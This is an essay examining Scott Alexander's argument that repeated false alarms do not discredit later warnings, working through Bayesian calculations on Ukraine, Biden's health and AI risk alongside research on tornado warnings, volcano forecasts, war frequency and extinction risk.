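# Scott Alexander's "Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument": do failed warnings discredit later ones?

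## What the post argues

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a short essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues against the common idea that we can ignore people's warnings if they warned us before and nothing happened. He calls this the generalized anti-caution argument because anyone can use it against any warning, sound or silly, until the disaster happens.

Alexander published the essay between 18 and 25 November 2024, in the weeks after the US presidential election. The blog's index for that year, Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2024), lists it between the weekly discussion threads for those two Mondays. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) released a reading on 5 December.

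### The doctor and the drug

Alexander starts with a hypothetical patient who wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether the drug is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. The doctor concedes that 100 mg was safe but advises against going any higher. The same thing happens at 250 mg and again at 500 mg. The patient now mocks the doctor as a fraud who has been wrong three times and should stop lecturing. The patient then takes 1,000 mg and dies.

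Nothing the doctor said was false. At each dose the doctor claimed only that nobody had yet shown it to be safe. The patient took this for a forecast of harm and marked it wrong. Alexander's moral is that a warning of the form "this will happen eventually, and it may be now" simply "doesn't count as a failed prediction" when now turns out not to be the time. With its steps written out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

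1. If people keep going, a harm will come at some point, and nobody knows where that point (the threshold) lies.
2. A warning is of use only before the threshold.
3. So a careful person who cannot see the threshold will start warning early and will warn again at each step.
4. All of these warnings but the last will be false alarms, meaning warnings that the harm does not follow, even if the careful person is right about the danger.
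5. Therefore a string of false alarms is what we should expect from a warner who is right, and it does not by itself entitle anyone to ignore the next warning.

Most of this is hard to fault, but it depends on the opening premise that the harm exists. That premise is easy to establish in Alexander's drug case, because every substance, even water, is toxic at some dose. It is harder to establish elsewhere. One reader complained on Astral Codex Ten that the essay's examples are either too obvious to matter (people die eventually) or assume what is in dispute (Russia will use nuclear weapons if the West pushes far enough). That is a fair complaint about how far the argument applies, but I don't think it refutes the argument.

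The post concludes only that if a threshold exists, false alarms will come before it. No number of false alarms can establish that a threshold exists.

### Ukraine, Biden and AI

Alexander applies the argument to three then-current disputes. The first is over the war in Ukraine, where some people feared that Vladimir Putin would answer new American weapons with a nuclear strike or a wider war. Commentators replied that he had done neither after HIMARS rocket launchers, ATACMS missiles or F-16 jets arrived, so the worriers were wrong and the West could escalate as it liked. Alexander answers that some provocation, such as a nuclear attack on Moscow, would surely start a world war, and that perhaps only Putin knows which provocations would. He adds that the worriers had meant that each new weapon carried a small risk.

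Alexander gives his own mistake about President Biden as an example. Critics called Biden demented in 2020 and again in 2022, and each time a good public performance seemed to prove them wrong, so Alexander ignored them when they said it again in 2024. He still thinks the Republican party machine was making the same charge at every election to see if it would stick, but he admits that the earlier false alarms lulled him "into a false sense of security" about a risk that recurred every year.

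On AI, he reports critics who say that safety advocates feared each larger generation of models and that each turned out safe. He gives them the doctor's reply. He needs to assume only that it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists, so the dispute is about when it will be able to. He thinks the first few tests for these abilities will probably find nothing, but that testing is still worth doing the tenth time.

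Readers on Astral Codex Ten disputed something in each of these. One followed Alexander's seven links to the Ukraine commentary and found that they all led to tweets. This reader pointed out that the first tweet made a different argument, that Putin had threatened nuclear war over tanks, HIMARS, ATACMS and F-16s, so such threats are a habit of Russian policy. That argument is better than the one Alexander attacks. People who make threats also decide whether to carry them out, while a doctor doesn't control what a drug does, so we can learn something about the person making the threats from a run of empty ones.

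Other readers said that people could judge Biden's condition without relying on his accusers. They noted that other Democrats returned to frequent public appearances in 2021 and 2022, after the worst of the pandemic, and that Biden largely did not. If they are right, part of Alexander's mistake was to track the accusers' record instead of watching Biden himself.

The AI case also has a gap, because Alexander names no warning that failed. He never mentions GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019, though other writers cite it as an example of a failed warning. When one reader asked for a link to any falsified prediction of AI danger, the critic who had brought up such predictions admitted having no idea where to find them.

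Alexander also moves from belief to policy when he writes that, since nobody knows where Putin's line is, "it's always reasonable to be cautious". Several readers objected that caution has risks too: a Russian victory might be very bad, and slower AI progress might mean slower cures for diseases. The drug story leaves out this problem, because Alexander gives the patient no illness and so nothing to lose by refusing the drug. His argument can show that a danger may still lie ahead, but not how much anyone should give up to avoid it.

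### Three claims in one

A few terms from probability theory help explain the essay. A base rate is how often a kind of event happens in general. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing new evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayesian updating gets from the prior to the posterior by changing the odds between two theories in proportion to how well each predicted what happened.

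A commenter on Astral Codex Ten illustrated this with a bus. Suppose the company cancels one bus in a hundred, and a fifth of the buses that do run are at least three minutes late. The prior probability that the ten o'clock bus is coming is 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. By 10:03 no bus has arrived. The chance of this was 20% if the bus is coming and 100% if the company cancelled it. Multiplying 99 by 0.2 gives new odds of 19.8 to 1, or a posterior probability of about 95% that the bus is coming, so the wait is still only weak evidence of a cancellation.

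Alexander runs together three claims that can stand or fall separately.

A single safe outcome is only weak evidence against a low-probability warning. Someone who puts the danger of a step at 2% expects it to go well 98 times in 100, and someone who sees no danger expects it to go well every time, so a good result only slightly favors the second view. This follows from Bayesian updating alone and doesn't depend on a threshold or on disaster being inevitable. It applies equally to an asteroid strike, whose chance stays much the same from year to year. A safe outcome does count heavily against a warner who was sure of disaster.

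Some risks rise as one continues, but this is a factual claim that needs support in each case. A larger dose is more dangerous than a smaller one, and an old man such as the Cuban leader Fidel Castro is more likely to die with each passing year. Alexander puts provocations of Putin and advances in AI in the same class. He excludes the warnings of Penny Panic, an invented pundit who predicts a Republican dictatorship at every election, because nothing makes that outcome more likely each time. Readers disputed his classification. One argued that states do not inevitably escalate as provocations mount, and that wars naturally end with one side suing for peace.

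A warner's poor record doesn't change the underlying risk. Biden's chance of dementia depended on his age and health, and would have been the same if no Republican had ever mentioned it. Anyone who raised their estimate because of the warning should return to the base rate if the warner proves unreliable. It is a mistake to go below the base rate, as if the warner's unreliability were evidence that Biden was healthy, and this is more or less what Alexander says he did.

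The drug story persuades so easily because all three claims hold in it. The doctor never says that harm is likely, the dose keeps rising, and the patient complains about the doctor's honesty. All three seldom hold in real cases. With Ukraine, a reader can accept that one month without escalation after a weapons delivery proves little and still doubt that each delivery is more dangerous than the last.

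### The coffeepocalypse

Seven months earlier, in April 2024, Alexander had responded on Astral Codex Ten to a related argument from a social-media thread, that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out to be safe. He parodied it by arguing that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast released a reading of the post, *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), on 3 May.

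Alexander then looked for a stronger version of the argument and considered two. The first was that most technologies do not go wrong, but people make the same argument about overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. The second was that prophecies of doom always fail, but overpopulation and global cooling threatened mass death, not the end of the world, and mass death has happened fairly often, as in the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. He also found similar reasoning on his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had enjoyed this story as a lesson in humility about superintelligent AI, and now had to ask how it differed from the story about coffee.

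The most promising reading Alexander found is that one example is meant to remind people of many others. Coffee brings to mind the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and so how often alarm comes to nothing. But tobacco and leaded gasoline are examples of the opposite failure, in which people worried too little and many died. Someone making the argument would have to show that false alarms outnumber ignored dangers, which Alexander places somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle". And if someone went looking for a fear that came to nothing, the example teaches people nothing new, because everyone already knew that such fears exist.

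Readers of Astral Codex Ten thought Alexander had dismissed the argument too quickly, and offered stronger versions of it. One was a rule of thumb that most threats fail to materialise when the people warning of them stand to gain from the alarm. Others read the argument as a general distrust of experts, or of long-range predictions of catastrophe. These versions at least give a reason to connect the old fear with the new one. The rule about people who gain from alarm is sensible when applied to a salesman, but works less well for a scientist with nothing to sell.

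The same readers pointed out that when people heed a warning and nothing bad happens, it can be hard to tell whether the warning worked or was mistaken. This difficulty doesn't arise in the drug story, because Alexander's patient ignores the doctor every time, so the warnings can't explain the safe outcomes. Many people remember Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on reaching the year 2000, as a false alarm, although companies spent heavily on repairs beforehand. Y2K is an unclear example, though, because one reader had expected serious damage in the roughly 25% of the economy that made no preparations, and was surprised when that part came through nearly unharmed too.

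The patient's reasoning is also better than the coffee argument, and Alexander's reply to the coffee argument does not work against the patient. Coffee has almost nothing to do with AI, and the people who feared it were not the people who fear AI now. The patient is judging the same doctor on the same drug, so the three safe doses are relevant evidence, though how much they should count is still unsettled.

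## How much one failed warning should change your mind

Alexander compares two theories about Ukraine. Under the first, each new weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2% chance that Putin uses a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. Under the second, the chance is zero. Suppose someone starts out giving the two theories even odds, and then three new weapons arrive without a nuclear strike. Alexander calculates that this person's belief in the first theory should drop from 50% to 48.5%.

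### From three safe deliveries to a hundred

If the risk is zero, three safe deliveries in a row are certain. If each delivery carries a 2% risk, the chance of three safe ones is 0.98³, or about 0.941. So if the two theories start out equally likely, three safe deliveries lower the probability of the 2% theory from 50% to 0.941/1.941, or 48.5%. A single safe delivery lowers it only to 49.5%.

Alexander stops at three deliveries, but small updates add up. After 34 safe deliveries, the probability of the 2% theory falls to 33.5%, because a 2% risk per delivery would have had about an even chance of causing a strike by then. After 100, it falls to 11.7%. The commentators who list the weapons that Putin has tolerated therefore have some evidence, though three or four weapons are much less evidence than they suppose. The result also depends on the prior. Someone who began 90% sure of the 2% theory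 would still give it a 54% probability after 100 safe deliveries.

For the next decision, what counts is the chance of a strike at the next delivery. A person at even odds puts this at 1% to begin with, 0.97% after three safe deliveries and 0.23% after a hundred. (All these figures hold the risk under the first theory at a constant 2%, although Alexander thinks it rises with each step.)

Alexander calls the calculation another version of his argument in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (January 2024), where he asked how much it matters whether Covid leaked from a laboratory. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that lab leaks cause a pandemic in 33% of decades or in 10%. The overall chance is then about 21% per decade. Proof that Covid leaked should raise that estimate to 27.5%, and proof that it did not should lower it to about 20%. Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous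 virology at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too.

Here the bad outcome changes the estimate about four times as much as the good one. The imbalance is far greater in the Ukraine example, where one nuclear strike would refute the zero-risk theory, while one safe delivery would lower the probability of the rival theory by half a percentage point.

Alexander allows exceptions, and one may apply to Putin. Some events are more like discovering how something works than drawing from a distribution. For example, someone whose spouse cheats at the first opportunity should expect it to happen again. Similarly, someone who thinks Putin's resolve is a fixed trait that the first serious test reveals will learn more from the first delivery of HIMARS than the 2% theory implies.

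### Penny Panic

The more confident a warner was, the more a safe outcome counts against them. The table shows the probability that the warner is right after a run of safe outcomes, starting from even odds between the warner and someone who sees no risk.

| Risk claimed at each step | After 1 | After 3 | After 10 | After 34 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45.0% | 33.5% | 11.7% |
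| 20% | 44.4% | 33.9% | 9.7% | 0.05% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Alexander makes the same point with Penny Panic, the pundit who keeps predicting a Republican dictatorship. Penny puts the chance at 90% per term. A listener puts it at 0.00001% but thinks Penny is just as likely to be right, so they average the two estimates and get 45%. (Alexander calls this an Aumann update, after Robert Aumann, who proved that rational people with the same priors cannot knowingly go on disagreeing.) The Republicans then win three times and democracy survives. Democracy surviving all three terms had a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand, if Penny was right, and was almost certain if the listener was right. The listener's confidence that Penny is right therefore falls from 50% to about 0.1%, and their estimate for the next term falls to 90% of 0.1%,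 or 0.09%.

That is a steep fall, but 0.09% is still 9,000 times the listener's original estimate. Penny's influence shrinks to the size of that original estimate only after seven safe terms. Listeners who give a wild claim equal weight at the start need a long time to remove its influence, even when they do the arithmetic correctly.

If Penny had said 2%, three safe terms would have barely hurt her credibility. Alexander has the listener agree with this milder Penny against a carefree friend who says 0.0001%, and by the same calculation as in the Ukraine example, the listener ends up split about 49 to 51 between them.

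All this depends on knowing what the warner claimed, and few warners state a probability. The 2% for Ukraine is Alexander's guess at what the worriers meant, and he says in the same passage that he knows nothing about Ukraine. A commentator who took them to mean 20% or 90% would be right to lose much more trust in them. A listener who can't tell, and gives the three readings in the table equal weight, should lower their trust in the warners from 50% to about 33% after three safe deliveries. Vague warners can also cheat by implying 90% beforehand and claiming afterwards that they meant 2%. Alexander's argument defends people who gave low odds at the time much better than it defends those who let their audience believe that disaster was close.

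### President Biden's age

Alexander could estimate the chance that Biden had developed dementia without considering the accusers' motives or record. He puts an old man's chance of newly developing dementia at about 4% a year. He had last paid attention two years earlier, so there was about an 8% chance that it had happened since. Counting from the 2020 debate that first reassured him, the chance would be about 15%.

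Commenters objected to relying on a base rate alone. Alexander would take Fidel Castro's yearly chance of death from an actuarial table, but one commenter pointed out that the table averages over people in very different health. Most old people who die in a given year are already visibly ill, so an old man in average health is safer than the table implies, and one with symptoms is in more danger.

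Biden's rare public appearances were a symptom of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that so few appearances were five times as likely from a president in decline as from a healthy one. That would raise the probability of decline from 8% to about 30%. Alexander's reassuring evidence was also weaker than it looked. Decline brings good days and bad days, and a president's staff can choose which days he appears, so one good speech is weak evidence that he is healthy.

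The commenters have the stronger argument. Alexander's 8% is a sensible estimate for someone who has not looked, but he could easily have looked, and he would have learned more from that than from either the table or the Republicans' record.

### Forty-nine false alarms in fifty

Even a warner who states the odds correctly will usually seem to be wrong. This follows from a rule that weather forecasters use to decide when a warning is worth giving. Suppose precautions cost C, and the harm has probability p and costs L if it catches people unprepared. Ignoring the danger costs pL on average, and acting costs C, so people should act whenever p is greater than C/L. If the harm costs 50 times as much as the precautions, the cutoff is 2%, and warnings given right at the cutoff are false alarms 49 times out of 50, even though all of them were good advice.

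*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering a shout costs $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, and as many as 90% of his shouts could be false alarms. The villagers stopped coming after two or three. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

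The numbers are similar for a real volcano. Ontake in Japan erupted in 2014 with little warning and killed 63 people. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) applied a machine-learning forecast to the volcano's seismic records for 2013 and 2014. It would have raised 40 false alarms and caught the eruption, and they estimate that acting on it would have cut losses by about 90%. They assume that people obey every alert and that evacuation prevents every death, and one eruption is a weak test. Still, closing a hiking trail 40 times does much less harm than 63 deaths.

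Alexander tells a parable about a queen who appoints experts to watch a volcano that has a one in a thousand chance of erupting in any year. The honest experts occasionally report that the lava looks strange, and she punishes them when nothing happens. Others always say the volcano is quiet, and she promotes them because they are nearly always right. Five hundred years later, only the second kind remain, and they are still saying the volcano is quiet when it erupts and kills everyone. Anyone who ranks experts by how often they are wrong, without considering how much harm each kind of error does, will promote the ones who never warn.

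But the queen would do no better with experts who raised the alarm every morning. The rule justifies a warning only when something has raised the probability above C/L, which seldom happens for very rare events. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows that as events become rarer and forecasts of them less accurate, a warning system beats doing nothing on average only if it warns much less often than the events occur. People who mainly fear a ruinous loss have reason to accept more false alarms. In Stephenson's example, a hazard strikes one day in 30 and causes a loss ten times the cost of protection. Minimizing the average loss means about five false alarms for each correct warning, while minimizing extreme losses means about nine.

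### What caution costs

The rule needs figures for both C and L, and Alexander gives neither. In the Ukraine example, C is the harm from withholding a weapon and L is the harm from a nuclear strike. Someone who fully accepts the 2% risk should withhold the weapon only if a strike would be more than 50 times as bad as leaving Ukraine without it. The person at even odds, who puts the risk at 1%, should withhold it only if a strike would be more than 100 times as bad.

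Commenters disagreed about how much harm this caution would do. One expected that if the West gave way to every nuclear threat, it would lose Ukraine, then Moldova and Georgia, and eventually a part of NATO that nobody would fight for. Another answered that three years of war had left Russia's army too weak to threaten Europe, so escalation was now the greater danger. Counting how often past warnings had failed could not settle their disagreement, because it was about the harm from caution rather than the chance of a strike.

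The losses from heeding warnings also add up. People who lose C each time they heed one will, after 50 warnings, have lost as much as they would have in the disaster. If the precaution doesn't work, they gain nothing in return. Villagers who run up the hill do save the sheep, but one commenter doubted that the United States would prevent dangerous AI by slowing down, since China or the US government's own laboratories might build it anyway. Americans would then have given up medical advances and still faced the danger.

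This objection weakens Alexander's argument about Ukraine more than his argument about AI. On AI, he asks only that developers keep checking whether their models have become dangerous. Testing is a much smaller burden than giving up the technology, so a 2% risk could easily justify tests without justifying a ban.

### Whether people stop listening

Alexander's lapse over Biden is an example of what disaster researchers call the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people slower to respond to the next warning. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes them useful for studying the effect.

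In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between places, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning.

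Later researchers asked people directly, with conflicting results. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed households within a month of a tornado warning. A county's actual share of false alarms helped predict whether people had taken protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This is hard to explain if distrust is the cause, since people can hardly lose trust because of a record they don't know. The National Weather Service does not announce its false alarms, and many respondents defined the term differently from the forecasters.

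Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found no such link with behavior. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. But false alarms made up about 87% of the warnings in the average respondent's county, and about 30% of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false, so the survey included few places with low false-alarm rates for comparison.

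Evidence from outside the tornado studies is also mixed. PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings. But Ardid and colleagues point to tsunami warning systems, where most people still evacuate despite frequent false alarms. The effect is probably real in some settings but not universal, and the tornado studies have conflicting results on whether it changes what people do.

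Where false alarms do make people less willing to respond, a warner has a reason to keep quiet about smaller risks. Roulston and Smith modeled a simple case where people's willingness to respond rises with the cutoff, the probability at which the warner speaks up. A boy who shouts when the chance of a wolf is 10% gets help one time in ten, while a boy who waits until he is certain always gets it. If precautions are very cheap and every level of risk is equally common, the best cutoff is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. A warner using that cutoff would say nothing about a 30% or 40% chance of disaster.

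Roulston and Smith prefer that forecasters publish the probability and let each listener weigh it against their own costs. A farmer and an airline can then use different cutoffs for acting on the same forecast, and neither needs to call it false when the storm misses. Publishing probabilities would also let others check the record of Alexander's worriers, since a person who has said 2% fifty times and seen one disaster has been about right.

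## When a long run of safe outcomes does count

Some careful warners are wrong about the danger, and they need a way to find out. Satya Benson, commenting on Alexander's post, asked what that way would be. If someone believes that a harm is bound to come sooner or later, and it never will, when should they notice their mistake? How much of the drug must the patient take before the doctor concedes that it is harmless?

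### Castro at 110 and at 150

Alexander answered by comparing two theories about Fidel Castro. Either Castro is mortal, with the usual chance of dying at each age, or he has found the Fountain of Youth. Immortality is very unlikely to begin with, and a few ordinary people do live to 110. Alexander therefore thinks that Castro reaching 110 should barely change anyone's mind, but that reaching 150 should change it, because a mortal man would almost certainly be dead by then.

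Real death rates show roughly when the change would come. *Human mortality at extreme age* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2020) analyzed records of people in Italy, France and other countries who had lived to at least 105, and found that after 108, a person has about a 49% chance of surviving each further year. Suppose a listener gives immortality a one in a billion chance when Castro is 90, and that one ordinary 90-year-old in 10,000 reaches 110. If Castro reaches 110, the odds of immortality are still only 1 in 100,000. After that, each birthday roughly doubles them. They reach about 1 in 80 when he is 120, about even at 126, and nearly 16 to 1 in favor at 130. A listener who had started at one in a trillion would reach even odds only ten years later.

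So the believer's starting confidence matters less than how soon further survival becomes very unlikely under their own theory.

Other commenters pointed out that when someone seems to have survived against the odds, the evidence may be wrong. Most claims to have lived past 120 rest on mistaken birth dates or fraud, so if Castro appeared to be 126, it would be sensible to check his birth certificate before believing in the Fountain of Youth. Similarly, if a patient survives ten times the expected lethal dose, the drug may be harmless, or the pills in that bottle may be duds.

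### A hundred boxes

Nobody has an actuarial table for a new drug or for AI. One commenter replied to Benson that the mathematics stays the same once someone spreads their probability over the possible thresholds. Another commenter illustrated this with a game. An assistant flips a coin. If it lands heads, she leaves 100 boxes empty, and if it lands tails, she hides a ball in one of them at random. A player then opens the boxes one by one.

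The sums are easier with 200 boxes, one of which certainly holds a ball, and a player who may open only the first 100. After k empty boxes, the ball is equally likely to be in any of the remaining 200 − k, of which the player can still open 100 − k. The chance that it is in the next box is therefore 1/(200 − k), and the chance that the player will find it at all is (100 − k)/(200 − k).

| Empty boxes so far | Chance for the next box | Chance for any remaining box |
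|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.67% | 33% |
| 90 | 0.91% | 9.1% |
| 99 | 0.99% | 0.99% |

If the ball is a bomb, each empty box makes it less likely that any box holds a bomb but more likely that the next one does. After 90 empty boxes, a critic who says there is probably no bomb and a warner who says the next box is the riskiest so far can both be right.

People find problems of this kind hard. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, tested 61 students on them. In one problem, a letter is 80% likely to be in a desk with eight drawers. After four drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 67%, and the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17%. Only 12 students saw that the first chance falls while the second rises, and none got all the numbers right.

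About two-thirds of the answers treated one of the two chances as fixed. Some students kept the desk at 80% however many drawers were empty. That would make the last drawer 80% likely to hold the letter, but the correct figure is 33%. A warner whose conviction never weakens makes the same mistake. Other students kept each drawer at 10%, and so missed that the risk at the next step grows. Falk and her colleagues then gave new students a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, which works the same way as imagining 200 boxes. A third of the first 54 students solved this version, but none of them could then solve a matching problem about a late bus.

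Another commenter's example shows that someone can reasonably stay confident through a long quiet period and then have to give up the belief quickly. Suppose they are 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days, and think it equally likely on each day. After 500 quiet days they should still be 98% sure, and after 900 days 91% sure. Their confidence should then fall to zero over the last hundred days if the event still doesn't happen. After 990 days it should be about 50%, even though the chance that the event happens the next day has risen from 0.1% to 5%.

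The belief fails because the believer named a last day for the harm to come, whereas someone who says only that it will come "eventually" never has to give up the belief. Alexander's argument is a reason not to judge warners too early, but those who rely on it should say by what date or dose they expect the harm to appear.

### What to count

They also have to decide what to measure. The same reply to Benson listed time, computing power and the amount of training data as possible scales for AI, but did not choose between them.

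The choice of measure matters even for drugs. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes the trials of BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug that acts on the nervous system. Volunteers took single doses of up to 100 mg, and the researchers saw no safety concerns. Other volunteers then took 50 mg a day for five days. They developed severe neurological symptoms, and one died. Each daily dose was well within the range that had seemed safe, but the total was 250 mg, two and a half times the largest single dose.

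For AI, the scale used to count failures can change an estimate several times over. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, would be built by 2036. He based the estimate on little more than the fact that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 and had not succeeded by the end of 2020. Counting the failures in calendar years gave a 4% chance, counting them in researcher-years gave 8%, and counting them in computing power gave 15%.

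The estimates differ mainly because researcher numbers and computing power were growing quickly. As the research group Epoch AI explains, Davidson's unit for computing power is a 1% increase in the largest amount used to develop any AI system. A year in which that amount doubles counts as about 70 attempts on this scale, rather than one, so many more attempts lay ahead than a count of years would imply. (Davidson's figure for computing power also gives half its weight to a later starting date.) These estimates deliberately ignored what AI systems could already do, so they are no guide to the present. But they show that people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same decades of failure.

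### Certain in the end, but not rising

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists things that must happen eventually, or very probably will, and says of each that "the chance gets higher" as one goes on. Neither of these claims implies the other. In the box game, each box is riskier to open than the last, although there may be no ball at all. A harm can also be certain to happen eventually without becoming more likely at the next step.

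The relevant quantity here is the hazard, the chance that an event happens at the next step if it has not happened yet. A large asteroid strike, for example, is equally unlikely every year but almost certain over enough millions of years, unless people learn to deflect asteroids. Even Castro would have stopped fitting Alexander's description if he had lived long enough, since Belzile and colleagues found no sign that the yearly risk of death keeps rising after 108. A 115-year-old is certain to die eventually but has about the same chance of surviving another year as a 109-year-old.

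An unknown threshold can behave in the same way. Suppose the chance that the threshold lies above x is 1/x, for every x ≥ 1. This chance shrinks towards zero, so anyone who keeps increasing x without limit is certain to cross the threshold. Someone who has safely reached x and then doubles it crosses the threshold with probability 1 − (1/(2x))/(1/x), which is always 50%. If they add one unit instead, the probability is 1/(x + 1), which falls from 50% for the step from 1 to 2, to 10% for the step from 9 to 10, and to 1% for the step from 99 to 100.

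So whether the risk rises, stays level or falls can depend on the size of the steps. The doses in Alexander's drug story go from 100 mg to 250, 500 and 1,000, and the models in his AI example grow tenfold at each step. On this curve, the risks would be very high but wouldn't rise from one step to the next. The later doses would carry risks of 60%, 50% and 50%, and each tenfold increase in model size would carry a risk of 90%.

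A long wait need not bring the next earthquake closer, even though pressure builds up on a geological fault. Sornette and Knopoff show in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake* that the effect of a long wait depends on how quickly very long gaps between earthquakes become rare. A long wait means that the next earthquake is nearer if these gaps become rare faster than they would under a constant hazard, and probably further away if they become rare more slowly. *Statistical Features of Earthquake Temporal Occurrence* describes this second pattern in earthquakes, and calls it paradoxical because stress on the faults increases with time.

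Not knowing the hazard adds to the effect. Suppose the last three gaps between earthquakes on a fault were 100 years each. Sornette and Knopoff's formula for a constant hazard gives an estimated average gap of 80 years if 20 years have passed since the last earthquake, and 125 years if 200 have passed. The longer quiet period is evidence that the hazard is lower, though the fault has not become safer.

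A claim that risk is rising therefore needs its own evidence. Pharmacologists have plenty of evidence that a drug's risk rises with the dose. Whether the risk of provoking Putin is rising depends on whether the provocations become more serious or merely more numerous.

### How long a quiet period has to be

When the hazard per step is constant but unknown, a long safe run can put an upper limit on it. With a 3% hazard, the chance of 100 safe steps in a row is only about 5%, so after such a run, a hazard much above 3% is hard to believe. In general, the limit is about three divided by the number of safe steps, so it never reaches zero.

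*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies this reasoning to all natural dangers together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000 each year, humans would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving that long. The true annual risk is therefore almost certainly lower, and probably below 1 in 87,000.

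Humanity's survival may be biased evidence, because nobody would be here to study it if humanity had died out. The authors tested several models of this bias and found that it usually changes the result little. In their simplest model, it at most doubles the ceiling on extinction risk. The bias is severe only if intelligent observers need a nearly fixed and very long time to develop, a condition they consider implausible. But their ceiling covers only dangers that our ancestors also faced. Nuclear and biological weapons are too new for 200,000 years of survival to be evidence about the risk they pose.

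Wars have a much shorter record. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Only five large ones, with at least 26,625 battle deaths each, began after 1939. Before that, a large war began about every six years. But even when Clauset simulated a world in which the risk of war never changes, 62% of the histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. He calculates that the pattern would have to continue for about a hundred years after 2003 to be strong evidence of a change.

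Clauset's model also gives a war as deadly as the Second World War about a 43% chance per century. At that rate, the world would have about a 64% chance of going 80 years without one. However, *Decline of war or end of positive check* (2020) cites several studies by other researchers that find a change around 1950 or 1965, and Clauset says his results rule out only a dramatic one. Still, people who take the absence of a third world war as proof that great powers no longer escalate are relying on a fairly short run.

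A run also counts for less if the harm takes time to appear. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, give the example of the Greenland ice sheet, which may already have passed the temperature at which it will melt, although nobody can yet tell. They use "the legacy of the past" to mean the probability that past steps have triggered a disaster. This probability falls as time passes without a disaster and rises again when people go further. Suppose a step has a 10% chance of triggering a disaster that would arrive after ten years on average, and that is equally likely to arrive at any moment if it hasn't already. After one quiet year, the chance that the disaster is on its way is still 9.1%. After ten years it is 3.9%, and after thirty years about 0.5%.

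Several quick steps can therefore all look safe only because the harm has not had time to appear. Liski and Salanié find that the best policy is sometimes to pull back, wait for the legacy to shrink, and then go further. This holds when caution would make the disaster much less harmful. If caution would barely reduce the harm, a large legacy can be a reason to carry on and enjoy the benefits while they last.

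### Dangers that give early signs

One commenter on Alexander's essay objected that people can sometimes wait for a sign of trouble before becoming cautious. Putin could retaliate in smaller ways before using nuclear weapons, for example by sending advanced anti-ship missiles to Yemen. If he is likely to start small, the West can keep supplying Ukraine until he does. Another commenter noted that doctors can usually detect a fatal cancer months before the patient dies, so a clean examination is good evidence that Castro will not die of cancer next month.

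The absence of early signs is more reassuring when the danger would reliably produce them. Suppose a danger has a 10% probability and would give an early sign nine times out of ten. If people look and find nothing, the probability falls to about 1.1%. If the danger would give a sign only half the time, the probability falls only to about 5.3%.

The early signs of danger from BIA 10-2474 appeared in animals, not in the people who took single doses. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports that some animals died in studies that raised the dose to find the most they could tolerate. Animals also became weak and unsteady at doses below the toxic level. These signs look ominous now, but at the time it was not obvious what the deaths meant for people on much smaller doses, because researchers give animals very high doses to find out what harms them.

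Waiting for a warning sign makes sense only if people can recognize the sign and it comes early enough to act on. The commenter who suggested waiting in Putin's case doubted that it would work for AI, expecting most early signs of danger to be disasters themselves. That is a good reason to test models for dangerous abilities, as Alexander recommends. A model's failure on a well-designed hacking test is better evidence of safety than the fact that it hasn't hacked anything yet.

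### Safe steps that make later steps safer

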